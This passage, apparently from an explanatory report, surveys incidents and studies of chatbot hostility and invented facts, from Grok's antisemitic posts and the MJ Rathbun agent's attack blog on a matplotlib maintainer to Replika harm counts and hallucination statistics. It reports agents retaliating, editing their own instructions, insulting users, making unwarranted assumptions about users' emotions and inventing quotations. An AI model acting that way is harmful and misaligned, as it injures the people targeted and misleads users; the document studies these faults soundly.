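Some readers suspected that Reddy had secretly added instructions by voice, because the word "Listen" appears on its own in the copied quiz. It could equally be the label of a button that reads the question aloud, and no evidence of a hidden recording has emerged. A commenter on Morales's article suggested that Gemini had produced an example of verbal abuse of an elderly person without introducing it as an example. This is plausible because the homework covered elder abuse, but it would be strange for one person to address another as "human".

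### Grok, a stranger and her surname

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot from a video. It tagged an X account as hers, called her a "radical leftist", and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in recent floods in Texas. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) found that what appears to be the same video was posted on TikTok in 2021, four years before the floods. The X account seemed to have no connection to the woman.

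After the false identification, Grok commented on the account's surname, Steinberg, adding "Every damn time, as they say." When users asked what that meant, it replied that the name was of Ashkenazi Jewish origin and repeated offensive stereotypes about Jews. A user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with the supposed problem, and Grok named Hitler.

Grok also made offensive comments about Polish politicians, including the prime minister, Donald Tusk, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025). A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts after authorities said they insulted President Erdogan and Turkey's founder, Atatürk.

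Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Neo-Nazi accounts had goaded it, but it made some of its Nazi references without such prompting, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Engadget also quotes xAI's more detailed explanation that, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code outside the language model accidentally restored some old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours.

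To find the instructions responsible, xAI ran *ablations*, tests in which engineers remove one part of a system at a time to see whether its behaviour changes. It blamed three instructions: to speak bluntly and not fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post being answered, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread. The second instruction explicitly called for the mirroring that Microsoft had described as a tendency of Bing's model.

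NPR pointed to a different instruction, under which Grok was not to avoid politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated". xAI had added it to the system prompt the previous weekend and removed it on 8 July. Both sets of instructions were in force during the incident, so both may have contributed. Neither set included an instruction to identify strangers, and Grok's accusation against the woman was unsubstantiated.

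xAI stopped Grok's text replies, deleted many of the posts, removed the old code and published the new system prompt. It had also published the prompt after an incident in May, when Grok repeatedly raised false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. The company blamed that incident on an unauthorised change to the prompt.

### MJ Rathbun and Scott Shambaugh

An *agent* is a language model connected to software tools so it can carry out a series of actions with little supervision. In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing graphs. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a newly released system for setting up such agents. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, rejected the change. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and Shambaugh had set this task aside for beginners. He had spent longer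 describing it than he would have needed to write the code.

The agent's website then carried a post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh. It accused him of "gatekeeping" and said he had rejected the code because he had decided that AI agents were not welcome, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. The post was right that Shambaugh had turned the code down because an agent wrote it. But it treated a project rule as a flaw in his character, and he reports that it also contained obvious hallucinations.

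Shambaugh's series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), examines who was responsible for the attack. The first evidence was a record of the agent's account activity on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers share code. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack appeared eight hours in. Shambaugh took this pattern as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is good evidence that a program was running the account, but the record would look much the same if a person had ordered the attack in a single message to the agent.

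The operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The agent's job was to find and fix errors in scientific software and to blog about its work. The operator said they had sent it only short messages, such as "respond how you want", and had not ordered the attack or read it before the agent published it. One sentence in their statement, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", contradicts the rest unless a "not" is missing. After the agent reported negative reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional". They left it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

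The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so it is unclear which model wrote the post. No developer has explained this incident the way Microsoft and xAI explained theirs.

The operator also published the agent's personality file, SOUL.md, a page of plain English that OpenClaw gives the model as standing instructions. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, call things out, champion free speech and not "stand down" when it was right. The agent was also supposed to prefer "charm over cruelty", and its "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information. The file contained no instruction to take revenge. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, because getting a model to behave badly usually takes elaborate tricks to bypass its safeguards.

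An agent can edit its own SOUL.md, and OpenClaw's default version encourages it to. The operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech were added. Some lines contain human-looking mistakes, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", while others read like AI writing.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without being told to. In that case, either the operator wrote a combative personality file or the agent's own edits made it combative, and he thinks the truth is probably somewhere between the two. He notes that the agent published long, researched posts faster than a person could have written them. The operator's statement also differed in style from the agent's posts, even in the kind of apostrophe it used. The agent later apologised and did not attack anyone else, which does not look like trolling.

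Shambaugh puts the chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20%. The operator is anonymous, could have invented the personality file, and could message the agent throughout the 59 hours. Somebody also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency an hour or two after the story spread, which suggests a possible financial motive, though Shambaugh thinks it was more likely created by an unrelated opportunist. He gives the remaining 5% to a human posing as an agent, and cites a Tsinghua University study estimating that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

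These odds are Shambaugh's own estimate, and he was the target of the attack. The speed and style of the posts are strong evidence against a human author, but much weaker evidence on whether the agent acted alone or followed an order. The main evidence on that question is the account of an anonymous operator, who has a reason to play down their part. The agent wrote that its instructions to stop arguing came only after the incident, but in the same discussion it claimed to have deployed itself. Shambaugh gives that comment little weight.

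Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive. By then the attack had persuaded some readers. He estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account of events or the original discussion.

### The invented quotations

On Friday of the same week, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the attack. It presented several sentences as quotations from Shambaugh's blog, but he had never written them. One was a claim that communities built on trust and volunteer effort would need new tools and norms, which was bland and reasonable enough that readers had no cause to doubt it. Ars Technica withdrew the article that day, and its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologised for publishing "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool".

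Shambaugh's blog blocks AI programs from reading it. He guessed that the reporters had asked ChatGPT or a similar tool for quotations, and that it had made them up when it could not open the page. In the Walters case, ChatGPT had similarly summarised a lawsuit behind a link it could not open. In a Bluesky statement that 404 Media later added to its report, Benj Edwards, one of the article's two authors, said he had been ill and in a hurry, and had accidentally used ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog in place of Shambaugh's own words. Both explanations could be right if ChatGPT produced the paraphrase without reading the page.

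Edwards knew the subject well. He had reported on Bing Chat's launch, and Willison notes that he argued for the term "confabulation" in April 2023. He still missed the false quotations because they resembled what Shambaugh might have said and he did not check them against the blog.

### Condescension and unrequested concern

The Chinese company Tencent has apologised twice for insults from its chatbot, Yuanbao. In January 2026 a user who asked Yuanbao to debug and change some code received replies such as "Get lost" and "Can't you debug it yourself?" The chatbot also called one of the requests "dumb". The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026) reports that this happened twice within two hours and that the user shared screenshots and a screen recording. The user said the prompts contained nothing offensive.

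Tencent called the replies a "low-probability anomaly" and said its logs showed no sign that a human had written them. According to TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026), the company also ruled out the user's actions as a cause and promised technical changes. The following month, a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a festive New Year image. After he requested several changes, it replaced the greeting with an obscene insult about his mother. TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026) reports that Tencent blamed abnormal output in multi-turn conversations. In both incidents the user was asking for revisions. Human programmers and designers can lose patience with such requests, and Yuanbao may have learned to respond this way from their writing, though Tencent has not said so.

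Other chatbots annoyed users by showing too much concern. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) admits that the previous version of ChatGPT's most-used model sometimes made "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". In OpenAI's example, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, and the old model begins by assuring them that they are "not broken", though the user had not suggested they were. Entrepreneur (2026) reports that users felt "infantilized" when ChatGPT told them to breathe or stop spiralling, and that some cancelled their subscriptions.

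OpenAI said the new model would use fewer such phrases. But in the reply that OpenAI presents as an improvement, the model describes what the user tends to want from relationships and says the user is moving to New York soon, though neither detail is in the user's question. ChatGPT can store details from earlier conversations, so these may come from conversations that the announcement does not show.

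Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, drew complaints for telling people to go to bed, which is hardly an insult but assumes that they are tired. Fortune (2026) quotes an Anthropic employee, Sam McAllister, who called this "a bit of a character tic" that the company hoped to fix in future models, but did not explain it. Fortune considers it unlikely that Anthropic wanted to protect users' wellbeing or to save computing power, the two popular theories, because Claude receives no information about how much a person has been using it.

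Some comments on a user's mental state may come from safety instructions. UX Magazine's *The Long Conversation Problem*, an opinion piece, quotes instructions telling Claude to avoid reinforcing a user's beliefs if it notices signs of mania, psychosis or a loss of contact with reality. The article complains that in long conversations these instructions make a helpful partner start treating users as potentially unstable. But a chatbot that ignored such signs might encourage a delusion. Judging whether a particular warning is baseless requires looking at what the user wrote, so the article's general complaint is not enough.

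### What came before the remarks

| Case | Apparent provocation | Instructions blamed | Preceding activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, 2023 | questions about its mistakes and a possible shutdown | none | long conversation |
| Gemini, 2024 | none | none | about 20 prompts |
| Grok, 2025 | goading by some users | three restored lines and a recent addition | public threads |
| MJ Rathbun, 2026 | rejection of its code | personality file | eight hours of work |
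| Yuanbao, 2026 | none reported | none | requests for changes |

Where there was a provocation, it was often mild. O'Brien questioned whether Bing should stay in service, and Shambaugh closed a request. People often respond defensively to criticism or rejection, and a model trained on their writing could reproduce the pattern without having any pride. In the Gemini and Yuanbao cases, the hostile replies followed ordinary requests.

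The evidence that instructions contributed to the hostile remarks is strongest for Grok, because xAI tested its instructions. MJ Rathbun's personality file makes the attack easier to understand, but nobody has published a test of what the agent would have done without it. Later experiments on personas address this question more directly.

Several of the cases involve long conversations, but this would be likely even if length had no effect on a model's behaviour. If every reply had the same one-in-a-million chance of being abusive, a conversation of 20 replies would be about 20 times as likely to contain abuse as a conversation of one. To show that length itself is a cause, Microsoft would have had to show that the twentieth reply is more likely to be abusive than the first. Its limit on turns would have reduced the share of conversations containing abuse whether or not length is a cause.

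Three of the hostile outbursts also contained invented facts. Bing claimed to have evidence of a murder, Grok misidentified a woman, and MJ Rathbun's post included false details about Shambaugh. Gemini's message was almost entirely contempt and made no factual claim that could be checked. The quotations in Ars Technica were false but polite. A handful of famous cases cannot show how often hostility and invented facts occur together.

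### What a single transcript cannot settle

A screenshot can be edited or leave out earlier messages. Reddy's shared conversation was better evidence because other people could open it on Google's site, and a news agency reported O'Brien's case. The first Yuanbao complaint disappeared from the social network RedNote within days, but copies of the screenshots and video survived and Tencent acknowledged the incident. Even a complete conversation usually omits the system prompt and any stored information about the user.

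A transcript also records only one of the replies the model might have given. Suppose a particular abusive reply has a one-in-100,000 chance of appearing in any conversation. A service handling 20 million conversations a day would produce it about 200 times a day, but an investigator who ran 1,000 test conversations would have only about a 1% chance of seeing it. Tencent's phrase "low-probability anomaly" may therefore be accurate, but it doesn't explain why the reply was possible or what made it more likely.

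Asking a chatbot why it made a hostile remark does not help much in finding the cause. Grok called its use of the name MechaHitler "pure satire", then later attributed it to a bug. Each explanation is more generated text, and the model may have no record of how it produced the original remark. To find a cause, an investigator needs to run the same conversation many times, change one thing at a time and count the hostile replies. Of the companies involved in these cases, only xAI has described doing anything like this.

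## Counts from chatbots in use

Researchers need large numbers of conversations, including unremarkable ones, to find out how common these faults are. Most conversations are private, so studies of companion chatbots rely on excerpts that users chose to publish. Such excerpts show what chatbots can do but are poor evidence of how often they do it.

### Replika on Reddit

Replika is an app that gives each user an artificial friend or romantic partner. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses posts from the largest Replika forum on Reddit, collected for the six years ending in March 2023. Many posts included screenshots of a few exchanges with the chatbot. The researchers extracted the text from these screenshots, which gave them 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users.

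Two researchers labelled a random sample of 2,000 excerpts by hand, using a list of 13 harmful behaviours. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Their kappa was above 0.67 for every behaviour on a set that both had labelled. OpenAI's GPT-4o then labelled the same 2,000 excerpts, and its agreement with the humans was 0.66, so the researchers let it label the other 33,390. They later checked 30 of its harmful labels for each behaviour, and agreement was 0.75.

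Of all the excerpts, 10,371 (29.3%) were harmful. The paper calculates each behaviour's share from a slightly smaller count, 10,314.

| Behaviour | Share of harmful excerpts | Share of all excerpts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 18.7% | 5.5% | calling the French Open a golf tournament |
| Sexual misconduct | 16.3% | 4.7% | continuing sexual advances after a refusal |
| Disregard | 13.2% | 3.8% | changing the subject when a parent mentions a bullied daughter |
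| Verbal abuse | 6.4% | 1.9% | "You're a failure" |

The overall figure is probably too high even for this collection. The human coders found harm in 454 of their 2,000 excerpts, or 22.7%. The rate in a random sample of that size should be within about two percentage points of the rate in the full set, so GPT-4o seems to have applied the labels more freely than the human coders did.

The category counts add up to the total, so each excerpt has only one label, and the study cannot show how often an insult and an invented fact occurred together. It also undercounts invented claims, because some are listed under other categories. One Replika told its user that it had slept with others, which falls under "infidelity". Another, asked for the most socially unacceptable thing it had ever done, said it had probably sneaked into a house and used a hidden camera, which falls under "privacy violations".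 Neither event could have happened, so both answers are confabulations about the chatbot itself, unless the users understood them as role-play.

Zhang and colleagues also classify the chatbot's role by who started the harmful exchange. They call the chatbot a perpetrator if it started the harmful behaviour and carried it out, and an instigator if it started by encouraging the user. If the user started, the chatbot was a facilitator when it joined in and an enabler when it approved or failed to object. The paper gives examples of all four roles but does not count how often each occurred, so the 29.3% combines unprovoked insults with violent role-play that users requested. The user whom Replika called a failure had only asked what it had learned about them. In another case, Replika swore at a user who had just given it a thumbs-down during a role-play. Some users were deliberately testing Replika,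 as in a popular challenge on the forum where they gave it an imaginary gun or knife to see what it would do.

### Why 29% of posts is not 29% of conversations

Suppose that users have a million conversations with a chatbot and that 10,000 of them, or 1%, contain something harmful. Users post one in 50 of the harmful conversations to a forum, because they are shocked or amused, and one in 2,000 of the others. The forum then receives 200 harmful conversations and 495 harmless ones. About 29% of the posts are harmful, compared with 1% of all conversations.

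In this example, a harmful conversation is 40 times as likely to reach the forum as a harmless one. If it were ten times as likely, a forum share of 29.3% would imply a true rate of about 4%. If it were 100 times as likely, the true rate would be about 0.4%. The forum share could also be too low, because users may be too embarrassed to post sexual or suicidal conversations. If harmful conversations were half as likely to appear as harmless ones, the true rate would be about 45%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias, but forum posts alone are not enough to measure it.

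An excerpt is also much shorter than a conversation, so it is less likely to include abuse. The two percentages would differ even if people posted excerpts at random.

A different sample of Replika users reported sexual harassment much less often. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, started with 154,315 English reviews of the app in Google's app store. They removed very short and very long reviews and kept 35,105 with a negative tone. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot, and human readers rejected 240 of the flags. The remaining 800 are about 0.5% of all the reviews, whereas sexual misconduct appears in 4.7% of the Reddit excerpts.

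Neither figure is a rate per conversation. A reviewer sums up weeks of use in a few lines and may not mention harassment, while a Reddit user picks out one striking moment. The researchers would also have missed any complaints in the reviews they discarded. The ninefold difference shows how much the choice of source can affect the result. In 177 of the 800 complaints, users described persistent misbehaviour, such as advances that continued after they had objected, so users' requests for erotic role-play cannot explain all of the sexual content.

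The same bias affects comparisons between behaviours. Misinformation was three times as common as verbal abuse in the Reddit excerpts, but the true ratio could be lower if users found silly factual errors more fun to share, or higher if they did not notice most errors. Users notice insults immediately but may believe a plausible false statement and so never report it.

### Comment Robert

The Chinese social network Weibo has a chatbot called Comment Robert that replies to some users' posts without being asked. Some replies are kind and others harsh, and users share them through an account called the "Robert Victims Alliance", whose community has more than 390,000 members. For *Is AI mingling or bullying me?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) gathered over 4,100 submissions from 2024, about 3,946 of them usable.

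The researchers checked Robert's replies for hostility with Google's Perspective API, a classifier that estimates how likely a general audience is to find a text toxic or insulting. On its scale from 0 to 1, the average scores for both toxicity and insult were consistently low. They then read a selection of conversations in which users had reacted with anger or distress, especially those where Robert's replies had scored low.

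In one of them, a user complained that somebody had confiscated their razor blades or tattoo needles. An early version of Robert told them not to worry and suggested another household tool for cutting their wrists. In others, Robert repeatedly answered ordinary posts with exaggerated praise, which the users took as mockery. Chen and colleagues call this "covert toxicity", meaning harmful content hidden behind humour, slang or casual phrasing.

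A classifier that relies on hostile vocabulary will miss such replies because they contain no insulting words or swearing. The meaning of many replies also depends on the post they answer. "What a genius!" is a compliment to somebody who has passed an exam and an insult to somebody who has failed it, but a program that scores the reply without the post must give it the same score in both cases. Robert's cheerful tone makes these replies even harder to detect, because a friendly phrase can count as evidence that the message is harmless.

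The average can also be low when some replies are openly abusive. If 2% of replies scored 0.9 for toxicity and the rest scored 0.05, the average would be below 0.07. The close reading found some hostility that the classifier missed, but it can't show how much was missed overall, because the researchers looked for conversations that had gone badly. Many users liked Robert and gave it affectionate nicknames, and posts that began in a negative mood were often followed by a more positive reaction to its reply. However, a separate program measured these moods, and Chen and colleagues warn that such tools struggle with informal Chinese.

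### Who was hostile first

Users also harass chatbots, and a chatbot that imitates the tone of a conversation may answer in kind. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) examined more than 30,000 screenshots posted in 2022 and 2023 on Reddit forums about Replika, Character.AI and similar companions. They used OpenAI's moderation tool to find messages with harassing, sexual, violent or self-harm content, then used GPT-4.1 to sort the chatbots' replies to those messages into types, such as refusing, retaliating and playing along.

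The chatbots played along with about 45% of harassing messages and 60–70% of sexual or violent ones. They politely refused or deflected fewer than 10% in each group. These figures are rough, because GPT-4.1 classified the replies and chose the right type for only 61.3% of the 100 that people also labelled. Playing along also doesn't necessarily mean insulting the user, since it includes replies such as a companion giggling when a user calls it stupid.

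The researchers also found that chatbots matched the intensity of users' messages, but only weakly for harassment. On a scale from 0 to 1, a one-point rise in the harassment score of a user's message was associated with a rise of about 0.12 in the score of the reply. This result is consistent with Microsoft's explanation that Bing reflected the tone of its users, but a slope this small leaves most of the variation in hostile replies unexplained.

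Chu and colleagues conclude that users overwhelmingly start the harmful exchanges, but their counts of the first message to cross the threshold for harassment support a weaker claim. In the first turn of the screenshots, users crossed it 827 times and chatbots 679 times. In the second turn, chatbots crossed it 780 times and users 529 times, and the chatbots' count was also higher in the third and fourth turns. Over all four turns, chatbots crossed it 2,339 times and users 1,947 times. Some of the chatbots' later messages may be responses to provocation, but the first message in a screenshot is seldom the first in the conversation.

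Users also have a reason to provoke a chatbot and post the result. When Chu and colleagues grouped the forum's comments on harmful outputs by topic, humour and entertainment was the largest theme, covering more than a quarter of the topics.

The operators of Chatbot Arena, a website where people try out and compare language models, have released a million of its conversations. These give a better view of users' behaviour than collections of screenshots do. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) studied the 777,453 in English, which date from April to August 2023 and involve 25 models. They searched users' messages with a list of hostile phrases and with labels from OpenAI's moderation tool. At least one method flagged about 5% of the messages. The researchers used a checked sample to correct a narrower set of flags for false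 alarms, and estimated that users mistreated the model in 0.90% of messages. Mistreatment here includes insults, threats and attempts to force the model to break its rules.

Even this lower figure is uncertain. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither method had flagged and found that four were mistreatment in a broad sense. The two methods also agreed very little, with a kappa of 0.12. Of the messages that only the moderation tool had flagged for harassment or hate, 8.1% were hostile to the model. Most of the others asked it to write something offensive, such as a racist joke. Chu and colleagues used a later version of the same tool, so some of their "harassing" messages may also have had a target other than the chatbot, or been part of a story.

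Some models received far more abuse than others. The share of conversations containing harassment by the user ranged from 0.54% for Claude 1 to 7.21% for FastChat-T5, a small open model. Most of the difference was already present in users' first messages, before the models had replied and could have provoked them. Harassment in first messages ranged from 0.20% to 7.03%, while harassment after a reply ranged only from 0.34% to 2.26%. The models attracted different users, or at least users with different plans. A fair comparison of how often two chatbots insult people would have to allow for this, because a model that attracts hostile users has more hostility to imitate.

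User frustration may also explain trouble in long conversations. In the same data, among conversations with at least 12 user messages, the phrase list flagged swearing, insults and similar hostility in 0.53% of users' second messages and 1.25% of their twelfth. Many of these flags are false alarms, but the rise suggests that users become more frustrated as a conversation goes on. A chatbot that reflects their tone could become more hostile too, even if the length of the text does not confuse it.

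Users were also more likely to be hostile after the model apologised. The phrase list flagged 3.16% of messages that followed an apology and 1.66% of the others. The apology may not be the cause, since models often apologise after making errors, and errors annoy people. The association weakened but did not disappear when Zeng and colleagues controlled for several features of the conversation, including earlier hostility. If a chatbot makes something up and the user calls it useless, the chatbot may reply in the same tone. Confabulation could therefore lead to insults even if the two faults have no common cause. The study covers only users' hostility, so it does not show how often chatbots reply this way.

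### Invented and unsupported claims in news answers

An audit, in which researchers check every answer to a fixed set of questions, also counts the false statements that users would not notice. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025) describes a large audit by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and its member the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers.

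The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and at least a minor one in 81%. Sourcing problems were the most common significant kind, affecting 31% of answers. They covered missing sources, claims that the cited page did not support, and sources that nobody could check. Accuracy problems came next, at 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, while the other three assistants had them in 30–37%.

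These percentages count other errors as well as confabulation. According to the press release from EBU (2025), the 20% with major accuracy problems includes both hallucinated details and outdated information, which is not invented. Some of the sourcing problems also involve invention, because an assistant that credits a claim to a page that does not contain it has made up the evidence.

One answer from Gemini combined several problems. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a satirical radio programme as if it were news. It linked the programme to a video from the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information. It also added invented words to a quotation from the programme. Treating satire as news is a different kind of error from inventing words, because the source was real but Gemini misjudged it.

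Across 3,113 questions, including extra ones that individual broadcasters had added, the assistants refused to answer 17 times, or 0.5%. In an earlier BBC audit, the refusal rate was 3%. An assistant can admit uncertainty without refusing, so the other answers were not necessarily all confident. But the assistants can rarely have given a plain "I don't know", as Dalla Barba and La Corte's patients did when asked about a forgotten date.

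The 45% figure depends on the questions asked. Sourcing aside, the journalists found significant problems in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The broadcasters also told the assistants to use their own coverage where possible. Ordinary users seldom do this, and it may have caused some of the sourcing errors. The raters were well qualified to spot misquotations of their own outlets, but they had a stake in the results because they worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their journalism.

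The assistants were already improving. When the BBC rated answers to its own questions, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in the first audit to 37% in the second. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the European Broadcasting Union was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026. The products that figure described were a year old by then.

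Newer audits are smaller, and their results are mixed. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the chatbots answered many questions reliably, but also presented outdated facts as current and rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Some answers changed from day to day, so a single round of questions can miss an error that another user will see.

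In August 2026 NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on foreign propaganda. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, which could lead a chatbot to invent a motive (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly corrected the falsehoods and did better than the search engines (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda*). The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

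## The statistical theory of why models guess

The assistants in the European news audit almost never refused a question, although some of their answers contained invented details. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses statistics to explain why language models guess instead of admitting they do not know. The researchers argue that pretraining would produce a model that makes up facts even if its training text contained no errors. Developers then compare finished models on tests that reward guessing, so later training does not stop it. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

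"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses a question about a birthday as its main example. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, when Adam Kalai was born, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

### Recognising a valid statement

The theory links writing a valid statement to recognising one. It divides all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. "I don't know" counts as valid, and gibberish belongs to neither set. Kalai and his co-authors assume that every statement in the training text is valid, which favours the model.

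They then imagine a test called *Is-It-Valid*. Half the items are valid statements, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the training text. The other half are errors drawn from E, each with an equal chance. The test-taker labels each item "valid" or "error", and someone who guesses at random will get half of them wrong.

Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. The researchers count a statement as labelled "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The *misclassification rate* is the share of items that the model labels wrongly. Kalai and colleagues prove that

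error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the chance that a statement the model writes is false. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. This ratio is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ (delta), measures how badly calibrated the model is. *Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time.

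The factor of two comes from the two ways a model can fail the test. One is to label an error as valid. The model then writes that error with probability greater than 1/|E|, while the error is the next test item with probability only 1/(2|E|). Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

The model may also give a valid statement too little probability and label it an error. A calibrated model gives statements below the cut-off the same total probability as they have in the training text. The valid ones can take up only a little of that total, at most |V|/|E|, because there are few of them and each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the rest must go to errors.

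Suppose a model has no information about one person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Leaving aside "I don't know", there is one valid date and 364 errors. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error. It therefore misclassifies the valid date, which makes up half the test. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, also 99.7%.

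### Why calibration matters

In this theorem, δ measures calibration only at the cut-off, by comparing the share of the model's output that lies above it with the share of the training text that does. Pretraining tends to bring these shares closer together because it penalises a model for giving real text a low probability. If 80% of the model's output were above the cut-off but only 70% of the training text were, moving some probability to the statements below the cut-off would reduce the penalty.

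A poorly calibrated model can avoid errors. One that answers every question with "I don't know" is never wrong. If 90% of the training sentences about birthdays state a date, this model's δ is 0.9, and the formula no longer guarantees any errors. However, the model would be very bad at predicting text, which is the purpose of pretraining. Poor calibration does not always prevent errors, since a model that gives everybody's birthday as 1 March is badly calibrated and nearly always wrong.

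Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. The theorem's minimum error rate therefore applies to pretrained models but not to the chatbots that people use.

### Facts that appear only once

Some statements are easy to classify because they follow a pattern. A model that has seen enough English can reject the misspelling "Greatings" without having seen it before. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has to have seen each one. The theory estimates how many birthdays the model has not seen using a method devised by the mathematician Alan Turing.

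Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't give that person's birthday. The next statement from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday isn't in the training text. A calibrated model will often give a date for such people, and the date will nearly always be wrong.

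The theory's best-known rule is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share that appears once estimates how often the model will be asked about people whose birthdays were not in that text. The model may still give the right birthday for someone mentioned once, since it may have memorised it.

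The full theorem subtracts some corrections from the 20%. One is 2/|E|, which is about half a percentage point for birthdays. Another is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training statements and ln is the natural logarithm. With 100 million statements, this second correction is about 1.5 points, so a perfectly calibrated model would have an error rate of at least about 18%. With one million statements, it is almost 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum falls below 8%. The theorem holds with a probability of at least 99%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate would be at most slightly above 20%, so the theorem's minimum is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

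### A little-known person

A pretrained model might be asked to complete a sentence that begins with a retired piano tuner's name and "was born on", when her birthday appears nowhere in the training text. If nine in ten such sentences in that text give a date and the tenth says that the date is unknown, a calibrated model will also give a date nine times in ten. Because it can only guess the date, about 90% of its replies will be wrong. Adding more "I don't know" examples to the training text would reduce the number of guesses, but a calibrated model would still guess about as often as the text gives a date.

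The theory predicts the error rate over everybody, not whether the model will get a particular person's birthday wrong. The model might have memorised a birthday that a local newspaper printed once. The theory assumes that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. If users ask about obscure people more often than that, the error rate will be higher.

The same reasoning applies to the piano tuner's birthplace, school, employer and children, so it predicts false biographies as well as false birthdays. Kalai and colleagues count a long answer as an error if it contains at least one falsehood. If biographies had ten details, each with an independent 20% chance of being false, 89% of them would contain an error. Real details are not independent. A Norwegian name, for example, makes a Norwegian birthplace likely, which helps make an invented biography believable.

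ChatGPT's story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, which mixed true details with invented ones, partly fits this theory. But the theory doesn't explain why ChatGPT invented a double murder rather than a career in banking, because it treats all false statements as equally bad.

### Testing the rule

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the rule on models simple enough to control completely. These were *bigrams*, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film entries, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often entries were repeated, had each model write 10,000 new ones, and counted the false ones. A bigram model can easily start with one film's actor and finish with another film's director, much as Bing combined the lives of two men named Battle.

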